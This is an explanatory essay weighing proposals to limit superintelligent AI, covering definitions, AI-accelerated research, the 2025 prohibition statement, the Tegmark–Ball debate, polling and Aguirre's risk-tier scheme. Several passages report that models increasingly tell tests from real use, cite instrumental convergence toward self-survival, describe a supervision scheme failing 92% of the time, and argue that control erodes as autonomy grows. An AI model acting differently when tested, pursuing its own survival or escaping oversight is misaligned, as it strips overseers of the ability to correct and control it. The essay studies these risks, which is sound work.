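# Strict limits on superintelligent AI: the case for waiting until safety is shown, and the objections

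## What superintelligence means and what a limit on it would restrict

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human performance in essentially all cognitive domains. As of December 2026 nobody has built such a system. Several companies are trying to, and some scientists, legislators and campaigners want to stop them until somebody can show that it would be safe. They argue that superintelligence built before then would not benefit humanity, whoever built it first. Their critics answer that limits would mean giving up large benefits, or that no government could enforce them. Much of the dispute depends on what counts as superintelligence and on how developers build these systems.

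### Superintelligence, AGI and narrow superhuman systems

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". This definition covers only performance, not how the system works, whether it has aims of its own, or whether it acts in the world or only answers questions. It is also vague in three ways, which is a bigger problem for a statute than for a work of philosophy. It sets no threshold for "greatly", doesn't specify how many exceptions "virtually all" allows, and leaves somebody to decide which domains are "of interest".

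Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI that roughly matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to make it measurable in *A Definition of AGI*. They used a long-established theory of human mental abilities to divide cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. They then adapted the tests that psychologists use on people. They explicitly compare AI with one well-educated adult, not with the pooled expertise of all such adults. OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories.

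Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence in Bostrom's words. They also define two other kinds of system that people often confuse with it. "Recursive AI" can do all AI research and development without human input. "Replacement AI" does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, so that human labour loses its economic value. Either could arrive before or after AGI.

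A system can be superhuman in one field without being superintelligent. A chess engine can beat every human player but can do nothing else. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes a scheme by Morris and colleagues that separates depth (performance on particular tasks) from breadth across tasks. The chess engine has depth but almost no breadth, while superintelligence needs a great deal of both. A limit on superintelligence would therefore not cover chess engines, but it would restrict building systems that combine great depth and breadth and, depending on its wording, some of the steps toward them.

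### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its developers start with a neural network, in effect a program with a vast number of adjustable values, and run enormous amounts of text, images and other data through it. An optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the values so that the network's outputs fit the data better. No one writes the resulting skills by hand or can simply read them from the values afterwards. The inner workings of models remain poorly understood, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

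Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that this process uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Training also requires specialised chips in big data centres, so compute is an obvious thing for a regulator to count.

Running a finished model, which is called inference, also uses compute. Developers have found that a model does much better on hard problems in mathematics, software and science if it can use extra inference compute to work through intermediate steps before it answers. They also refine models after the initial training, in a stage called post-training. During 2025 these two methods accounted for a growing share of progress, whereas earlier gains had come mostly from bigger models and more data. This is a problem for any limit that counts only the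 operations in the initial training run, because a model below the limit can still improve a good deal afterwards.

Developers turn models into agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps with limited human oversight. Agents write files, run programs, and hand parts of the job to other agents. Developers now use agents for AI research, among other tasks.

### AI that speeds up AI research

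Recursive self-improvement happens when AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says this starts when a system can develop its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened and was not inevitable. It also reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. In one experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But people still had to choose the problem and write the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

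Outside evidence followed in November, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with AI accounting for much of the speedup. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a wide range for the estimate, roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning.

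A doubling sounds modest. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it implies something much larger underneath. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) The argument goes in steps:

- A model's capability depends on its *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In growth rates the two add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, making two. To reach four while hardware still contributes one, better algorithms must contribute three. Cotra's own estimate is that algorithmic progress has sped up by a factor of about 2 to 3.
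- Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and also compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output goes as √(labour × experiment compute). With experiment compute held at its old path, a speed-up of 2 to 3 requires 4 to 9 times the labour.
- Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so holding the faster pace takes still more. Cotra settles on something like a tenfold increase in effective labour.

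If the acceleration compounds, what Cotra calls a "naive" extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The label is fair, because the equal weighting of labour and compute is a simplifying assumption, and squaring an uncertain number makes it more uncertain. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report a similar uplift, about twelvefold, but such self-reports probably run high. When employees in a March poll put their gain at about fourfold, Anthropic itself thought the true figure was somewhat lower. The speed-up may also be narrower than the headline figure implies. Epoch AI, a research group, found acceleration on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and none on a fourth, which allows models only five attempts at a coding task and no outside tools. Still, the case for limits requires only that superintelligence might come soon, which the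 evidence supports, and not that it is likely next year.

### Uneven ability in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had stood since 1859. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), from the Chinese science news site 科学网, reports that dozens of researchers compiled the code independently and that several separately written checkers accepted it. Within a day the Lean community declared its "full confidence" in the result, according to the statement reproduced in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Alpöge has not released the prose version, which runs to more than 250,000 pages,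 and mathematicians expect to need a long time to understand the ideas.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on ordinary paid work, using 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The professionals who first did the projects took 28.9 hours on average. An agent gets the same brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. As of late 2026 the best published result is 41.3%, from the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Fable's immediate predecessor scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

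The company whose model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis also sells the AI system that does best on freelance projects, but that system fails on more than half of them. The index is also easier than the labour market as a whole, because Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work and projects that require dealing with people. But the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in little over a year is very fast, and the remaining gap may not last.

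AI systems have uneven abilities, a profile researchers call "jagged", partly because some answers are easier to check than others. As Epoch AI points out, computers can automatically check answers in programming and mathematics, and developers have deliberately targeted both. No program can check as reliably whether a client would like a building design.

A jagged profile of abilities makes "all domains" hard to apply as a legal line. If a law forbade only systems that beat humans in every cognitive domain, a system with one stubborn weakness would fall outside it, however dangerous its strengths. *A Definition of AGI* produced this kind of result with the lower bar of matching humans. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the models of 2025 failed that test because it requires parity across the whole profile. A law could use an average instead, but then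 someone would have to choose the domains and their weights. *A Definition of AGI* concedes that its equal weights are one choice among many, and warns that a system could score 90% overall while having no long-term memory.

Another difficulty is that tests measure a system that already exists, whereas a rule against building it has to apply before training starts, when even the developer does not know what abilities it will have. Testing is also getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most relevant to automated research are becoming harder to measure, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that a definition nobody can measure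 is hardly a definition. That seems too strong a criticism of Bostrom's definition, which is clear enough about the extreme case. But the objection matters for a court or an inspector, and it pushes drafters towards things they can observe earlier, such as training compute or particular dangerous abilities. The bills in the United States and Britain each use their own wording.

### The argument for limits in six premises

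Supporters of limits put their case in many ways. Most versions draw on these premises:

1. Developers may build superintelligence soon.
2. Nobody can yet show that it would stay aligned (pursuing what its developers or users intend) or under control (open to human direction, correction and shutdown).
3. Failure could be irreversible.
4. Even obedient systems could displace people from work and from decisions.
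5. People can have most of the benefits without superintelligence, or can wait for them.
6. Governments can enforce a limit.

The conclusion is that nobody should build superintelligence until someone has shown it to be safe.

Premise 2 is a claim about evidence, so a person could think that superintelligence would probably behave well and still accept that nobody can show it. Strangers could certify the Riemann proof in a day because mathematicians had already agreed on an exact statement of what it had to establish. But nobody has an equally exact statement of "this system will remain under human control", let alone a program that checks it.

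Some of the premises could be false while others hold. A complete solution to alignment would remove premise 2 but not premise 4, since a perfectly obedient system can still take everyone's job. If premise 6 is false, a limit might do harm by holding back the developers who obey it while the rest continue. Someone could also accept all six premises and still want to build superintelligence, because they think getting large benefits sooner justifies a small chance of disaster. The argument therefore also needs a judgement, which no fact about AI will settle, about how much risk a few people may impose on everyone else.

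Evidence about the pace of research, like METR's, bears on premise 1. Eight cases test the others:

| Case | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The 2025 public statement | Whether builders should have to prove safety first (premises 2 and 3) |
| Anthony Aguirre's essay on keeping AI below autonomous general intelligence | Whether less powerful AI can deliver most of the benefits (premise 5) |
| The theory of human replacement | Whether obedient AI is a danger in itself (premise 4) |
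| The safety record of 2026 | Whether developers can show alignment or control (premise 2) |
| Bostrom's calculation of the cost of delay | Whether the benefits can wait, given the risk of permanent loss (premises 3 and 5) |
| The draft treaty | Whether states could enforce a limit on one another (premise 6) |
| The American and British bills | Whether a national law can define and enforce one (premise 6) |
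| OpenAI's proposal for a ceiling that rises with safety | Whether anyone can measure both capability and safeguards well enough (premises 2 and 6) |

### Prohibition, cap and pause

"Limit" covers any rule that restricts how capable AI may become, and the main kinds place different demands on whoever enforces them.

A prohibition bans a kind of system, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. The 2025 statement calls for one that would last until there is broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. Such a rule lets other AI development continue, so it depends heavily on how it defines the systems it bans.

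A cap is a numerical limit on something measurable. For example, a rule could bar developers from using more than 10²⁷ operations to train a single model. An inspector could apply this rule without deciding what counts as superintelligence. But the number of operations is only a proxy for danger, and as algorithms improve, the same number produces a more capable model.

A pause halts development for a time, whether or not anyone has set conditions for restarting. It needs no definition of superintelligence, but it also stops harmless work, and a developer who pauses alone may fall behind competitors. Accounts of Anthropic's position on a pause differ. *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a commentary on the company's June essay, says that Anthropic would support a coordinated international pause under certain conditions. Fortune (2026) described the same essay as "urging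 an industrywide pause". The difference matters because a company that will stop only if its rivals do can continue at full speed until they agree.

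## The 2025 statement calling for a conditional prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, published the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* and invited people to sign it. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that this development "will be done safely and controllably" and there is also "strong public buy-in".

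A short context note grants that AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity, then lists worries that run from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to human extinction. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition. The press release is looser. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, has "most cognitive tasks", and a system could meet that definition while still failing at a great many things. (FLI's site dates the release 27 March 2026, but it announces the launch, which Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reported on 22 October.)

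The signatories were an odd mixture. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, signed alongside Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former aide, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. So did Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. *Coalition Calls for Ban on Superintelligent AI Development Amid Safety Fears* noted that senior leaders of the major AI labs were absent.

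These people signed for different reasons. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded FLI, described some of them in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a November 2025 debate on the statement hosted by the podcaster Liron Shapira. In Tegmark's account, Mullen saw loss of control as a threat to national security, Bannon feared that American workers would end up living on handouts, and religious leaders worried about human dignity. Proof that superintelligence would obey its owners might satisfy Mullen, but it wouldn't address the fear that those owners will no longer need workers.

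AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories at the launch, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported over 15,000 later that day. By about 1 November 2025 the total was almost 65,000. An undated copy of the statement's page gives 71,390, of which 5,000 came from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. A 2026 version of FLI's list of its open letters gives 134,015. FLI checks email addresses and filters out duplicates, so most of the names are probably real. But people who sign petitions select themselves, and the total doesn't show how many others would have refused.

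### The two letters of 2023

FLI had tried something similar in March 2023, when it asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, but the labs did not stop. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it, though it did not commit them to any specific action.

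Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, places the 2025 statement between the two. Mowshowitz, who signed it but had declined to sign the pause letter, reads it as roughly a ban, under present conditions, on any action with a substantial chance of directly bringing superintelligence about. Ordinary AI development could continue. Mowshowitz added that the statement's loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within a few years, so if they were right, it would restrict very little in the meantime. This point is less reassuring now, after a year of accelerating research, than it was in October 2025.

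The 2023 pause and the 2025 prohibition also differ in how they would end. The 2023 letter set a minimum length for the pause but no safety test for resuming work. The 2025 statement sets conditions for lifting the prohibition, so it would stay in place for thirty years if nobody learned anything about controlling AI in that time. Signatories disagree about whether this is a ban. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, said in the press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described the statement as an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Which description fits depends on whether anyone can meet the conditions.

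### Who has to prove what

Whoever carries the burden of proof loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If critics carry it, developers may build superintelligence until someone shows that it is dangerous. FLI wants developers to carry it, which would bar them from building superintelligence until they had shown that it was safe.

Tegmark's main argument is that other industries already have to show safety first. A drug company has to satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a medicine. The builder of a nuclear reactor, in Tegmark's account, has to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before construction starts. Tegmark accepts that societies often do well by learning from accidents, as they did when car crashes led to seat belts and speed limits, and would leave most AI to that method. But the method fails when a single mistake could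 be final, which is why nobody lets people buy hydrogen bombs on the promise of paying compensation afterwards.

Tegmark's opponent was Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and is now at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Ball agreed that liability law works badly when a company causes harm larger than its assets. If an AI model helped someone start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, the victims could bankrupt OpenAI and still go mostly uncompensated. But Ball argued that anyone who proposes advance approval also carries a burden of proof, because such regimes are costly and lock in the assumptions of their time. The FDA's trials, for example, measure average results across large groups of patients, on the assumption that a disease is much the same in everyone. They are poorly suited to modern cancer treatments, which may have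 to be designed for one patient.

Ball also doubted that any leading company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects, wouldn't have released it either if they had known. Tegmark's point seems stronger to me, because the burden-of-proof argument applies even to well-meaning developers who don't know their product is dangerous.

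Ball and Tegmark disagree largely about probability. Ball puts the chance that AI takes over the world and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark puts the chance of losing control, if governments impose no safety standards, above 90%. But even Ball's figure equals the annual limit that Tegmark quoted for the risk of a reactor meltdown, which would not kill everybody. If an AI takeover killed all eight billion people, a 0.01% chance of it would amount to 800,000 expected deaths. So even someone who shares Ball's estimate has a reason to ask developers for evidence, though how much evidence depends on what people would lose from the delay.

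Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, compares the development of superintelligent AI with the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, an essay for the London defence think tank RUSI. Before the test, some of the scientists worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. They did the calculations, concluded that this was extraordinarily unlikely, and went ahead. Browne writes that today's leading AI scientists, by contrast, report no technical means in sight of controlling systems more intelligent than people.

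The physicists did their calculations in the middle of a war, when they had every reason to hurry, which counts against the claim that competition leaves no time for safety. But they also had a precise question, whether a nuclear reaction in the air would produce heat faster than the air lost it, and they could answer it from known physics without exploding anything. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for superintelligence, so "the opposite" is a little too strong, because the scientists Browne cites have no agreed method for calculating the risk. Tegmark mentioned one attempt, a paper with three MIT students on a scheme in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. By Tegmark's account, control failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. That result covers only one scheme and depends on the modellers' own assumptions, so it is far less conclusive than the physicists'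 calculation.

Trinity is also a poor model of consent, because the people building the bomb judged the risk themselves and the rest of the world had no say. FLI's two conditions are meant to prevent that.

### What would count as scientific consensus

FLI does not specify who would judge whether the conditions are met, what threshold would apply, or which scientists would count as qualified. The wording of the safety condition also varies. The 2025 statement requires consensus that development "will be" safe, which is a prediction about an actual project, including its developer, budget and deadlines. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* reproduces, repeats both conditions but requires only consensus that it "can be done safely". Scientists could agree that a careful team can develop superintelligence safely and still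 expect the team actually building it to fail.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a survey that asked thousands of AI researchers, in four different wordings, about the chance of extinction or something similarly bad. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for three of the wordings and 10% for the other. These answers are three years old, and people who build AI systems are not necessarily good at forecasting. Still, half of the respondents gave 5% or more, so opinion would have to change a great deal before there was a consensus that superintelligence will be safe.

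The result would also depend on whom the pollsters asked. In a survey of AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The experts who worried least were the least familiar with such ideas. Polling only specialists in AI safety would therefore tilt the result towards caution, while polling everyone in machine learning would include many people who had never encountered the main arguments.

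A panel could decide instead. In the debate, Tegmark described something like the FDA, in which independent experts with no financial stake weigh harms against benefits. Running a panel is easier than establishing a consensus, but panel approval is a weaker requirement, because a panel can approve something over the objections of half the field. The *International AI Safety Report* shows that more than 100 experts can at least produce a joint account of the evidence, but they don't license anything and haven't been asked to.

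The harder problem is whether scientists could agree that a superintelligence is safe without building it. Ball told Tegmark that researchers cannot do this work "speculatively" and have to build at least large parts of the system and study it under constraint. Others in the argument over the statement replied that researchers can prove safety beforehand. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can strictly prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, as other industries do.

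The statement leaves researchers free to study weaker systems and extrapolate. Reactor engineers do this all the time, and it works because steel and uranium behave the same way in the laboratory as in the plant. Extrapolation has been less reliable in AI. Anthropic's agents found a way for a weak model to supervise a stronger one, but the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. A more basic difficulty is that studying a system too weak to escape human oversight reveals rather little about what it would do if it could escape, which is what researchers most need to know.

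DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for student debaters, concludes that nobody can cleanly meet either condition, so the prohibition is permanent in practice. I would put this less strongly, since a good theory of how trained systems acquire their aims could change this, but no such theory exists. Ball objects to the conditions more than to the ban. Mowshowitz quotes him telling the blogger Scott Alexander, who had defended the statement, that a text saying "we shouldn't do this ever" would have met with silence and that the problem was the phrase "until proven safe". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed that the drafters meant those words as a concession to people like Ball. A permanent ban is not an absurd result if safety cannot be shown, but supporters who present the statement as a modest safety requirement should admit that the ban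 may become permanent.

### The poll, and what public buy-in would mean

FLI released a poll with the statement. The firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The description told them that Meta and OpenAI intended to build it and that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. It also mentioned "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". Respondents rated lists of both, and the report groups their views on development like this:

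| View of superhuman AI | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 16% |

The split between the first two rows comes from Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, which discloses that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a donor to its publisher. Only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible", which FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) rewords as support for "fast, unregulated development". Tegmark went further, telling the press that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes everyone who was ambiguous or unsure, as well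 as the roughly 11% who would leave the matter to normal business. The poll supports a figure of 64%, which is already a large majority.

Some of the other answers are a reason for caution in relying on such questions. When respondents rated several policies separately, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but even more supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both. And 23% of all respondents called the potential extinction of humanity a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI, perhaps because they found extinction far-fetched or misread the negative in the question.

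Among those who knew most about what current AI can do, 72% fell into the first two rows, compared with 49% of those who knew least, so ignorance does not explain the opposition.

Later polls give a less clear picture, partly because they asked different questions. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults from 7 to 16 October 2025, starting two days after FLI's pollsters finished, and found that people saw both risks and benefits, much as they had in 2022. In February 2026, FLI polled 1,004 likely voters and had them choose between opposing statements, which prevented them from agreeing with everything. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI. But this format is fair only if both options are reasonable, and FLI summed up the alternatives as a "pro-human" future and a race towards "human replacement",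 which is an easy choice for most people. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports an undated survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in which majorities across party lines said that government had not done enough to regulate AI, though people can want more regulation and still want superintelligence.

The University of Maryland used a better design in the summer of 2025, when it asked 1,202 adults about a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. It first gave them briefings and the strongest arguments on each side, which experts from both camps had reviewed, and 74% then favoured the treaty. Pollsters could ask about superintelligence in the same way and include a trade-off, such as a cure that arrives ten years later. Without a trade-off, a poll shows that people are wary and would like conditions, but not what they would give up for them.

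FLI's own numbers also leave it unclear whether its second condition, "strong public buy-in", would be met. If scientists confirmed tomorrow that superintelligence was safe, and everyone who had been waiting for this changed sides, support would reach 66%, counting respondents whose position was ambiguous and those already willing to see it developed. Another 30% would still say never. FLI does not say whether two-thirds of one country is enough for something that affects every country.

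A commenter on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met such conditions. Probably none has. The argument for holding superintelligence to a stricter standard is that nobody can opt out of its risks the way a person can decline to own a cellphone, and that the gains might go mainly to the one or two countries that build it.

### Ball's objections and the replies

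Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly, but does take the prospect of superintelligence seriously. Wiblin, who interviewed Ball at length, reports that Ball considers some form of it very likely within 20 years.

Critics object partly that the statement is vague. A ban needs a statute that defines what is banned, and Ball expects any definition to cover things people want. Ball imagined a system that had largely solved mathematics, sped up several sciences, and reasoned about law and wrote code better than any human, and guessed that it would exist by about 2030 without threatening anybody. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026 has made that example less hypothetical. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, made the same objection more crudely, calling the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

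Tegmark has two replies, which do not fit together very well. First, he argues that a petition may be vague. People rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour", and the demand created the political will to work out the details. Alexander defended the statement on similar grounds. This succeeds as a defence of a petition. Second, Tegmark argues that the law need not mention superintelligence at all. It could list outcomes that society will not accept, such as the overthrow of the government or help for terrorists making bioweapons, and require companies to show that their systems will not cause them. This avoids the need to define superintelligence, but it replaces a ban on one kind of system with a licensing scheme for every powerful one, including many that the statement was not supposed to affect. Ball noticed the switch, and remarked at the end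 that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself.

Ball objected that a licensing board of union representatives and other interested parties could block a beneficial model because it would displace jobs, even if every member agreed that it could not take over the world. Tegmark accepted that this could happen and offered to start with one light requirement, a quantitative case that the system will not overthrow the US government. Ball had already said that a public vote on that narrow question would not worry him much. The two are close here only because the narrow test leaves out the concerns about work and dignity that led many of the signatories to sign.

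Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* objects that a ban would deprive people of a friendly superintelligence that could detect and neutralise hostile ones. The objection depends on that system being trustworthy, which nobody can yet show.

Ball's most serious objection is that a conditional ban would concentrate power. If scientists have to build superintelligence to learn whether it is safe, then a ban that can be lifted requires some approved place to build it. Ball's original post, quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*, calls this a "sanctioned venue and institution". A consortium of governments, which already have armies and police, would then have sole control of the most powerful technology ever made. Ball thought this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", and told Tegmark that the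 outcome to fear most was a kind of tyranny, with a few people in control, a protected class below them and a large underclass with almost no say.

Mowshowitz answers that Ball allows only two possibilities, building superintelligence as soon as anyone can or giving a global body unchecked power, when there are others. Governments ban other unsafe technologies without granting anyone a monopoly on them. Tegmark could add that the present race also concentrates power in a few companies that nobody elected.

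These replies hold up if the ban stops everyone from building superintelligence. Such a ban would still need inspectors with real authority, which the draft treaty meant to put the statement into practice tries to define, but inspectors don't gain ownership of a technology by stopping it. The replies are much weaker if the ban allows an official project to carry out the research. Supporters who want scientists to be able to lift the prohibition have to say who may run the dangerous experiments and who would watch them. If nobody may run them, the consensus needed to lift the prohibition has to come from theory and weaker systems, and may never be reached.

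## Aguirre's proposal to keep AI below autonomous general intelligence

If the prohibition in the 2025 statement might never lift, it matters a great deal what people could have in the meantime. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who runs the Future of Life Institute, thinks they could have nearly everything they want from AI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that governments "close the Gates" to superintelligence and to some systems below it, and that companies build powerful tools instead. Aguirre posted a first version in November 2023. The revision of March 2025 came out seven months before the statement and is far more specific, with definitions and numerical thresholds that can be applied to the AI systems of late 2026.

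### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre suggests reading AGI as *autonomous* general intelligence. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth of scope and the ability to pick up new tasks, and intelligence is competence at cognitive work. A system can be strong in some of these and weak in others. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human but does nothing else. A self-driving car is autonomous but does one narrow job. Aguirre classifies GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor expert.

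Aguirre considers AI most dangerous when it is highly autonomous, general and intelligent, because a weakness in any one of these gives people some control over the system. The designers of a narrow system have a fair idea of how it can go wrong. A passive system gives its answer to a person, who decides what to do with it. Competent people can spot the mistakes of a system that isn't very intelligent. A system strong in all three chooses its own steps in any field, and does so better than the people who would have to catch its errors. It could also replace a worker outright, which Aguirre thinks is the main reason companies want it.

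This claim is about where the risk is greatest, and it has exceptions. For example, a narrow, passive system with expert knowledge of viruses could help somebody start a pandemic, so Aguirre would regulate it more strictly.

Aguirre also uses some terms in unusual senses. By "full" AGI he means a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no single person can do. That is well above AGI in the ordinary sense and close to what most writers call superintelligence, a word he reserves for systems that far surpass human experts collectively.

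The three properties sort AI systems into risk tiers (RT), with the amount of computation as a separate test at the top:

| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
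| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a bounded risk, plus controllability, alignment with human values and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in running | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same |

(A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.)

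This scheme does not ban AGI as such, despite the talk of closing gates. A developer who could guarantee a bounded risk would get a licence at RT-3, and only the amount of computation triggers a prohibition. In practice, this may differ little from a ban, since nobody can give such a guarantee today.

The definition of strong autonomy covers a system that performs complex, many-step tasks without significant human oversight, or one that "can easily be made to". A model that only answers questions therefore counts as autonomous if a programmer can readily connect it to tools and let it run.

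### Why control would fail as the gap grows

Aguirre separates control from alignment. Parents are aligned with their children, whom they try hard to keep safe, but the children don't control them. A boss can control an employee who disagrees with him about everything but still follows orders. In Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), a podcast interview by Spencer Greenberg, Aguirre said that to survive, people would probably need a superintelligence to be aligned with them as parents are with their children, because controlling it would be impossible.

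Aguirre developed the argument in *Control Inversion*, a November 2025 paper. The paper counts a system as under meaningful control only if people can understand what it is doing, change its goals, set bounds on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

The proposal starts from a premise that is close to true by definition. Autonomy is the ability to keep acting without human input, and control requires human input, so more autonomy tends to mean less control. This hardly matters with a weak system, because somebody can check its work afterwards. Checking gets harder as the system becomes faster, more complex and better at strategy than its overseers.

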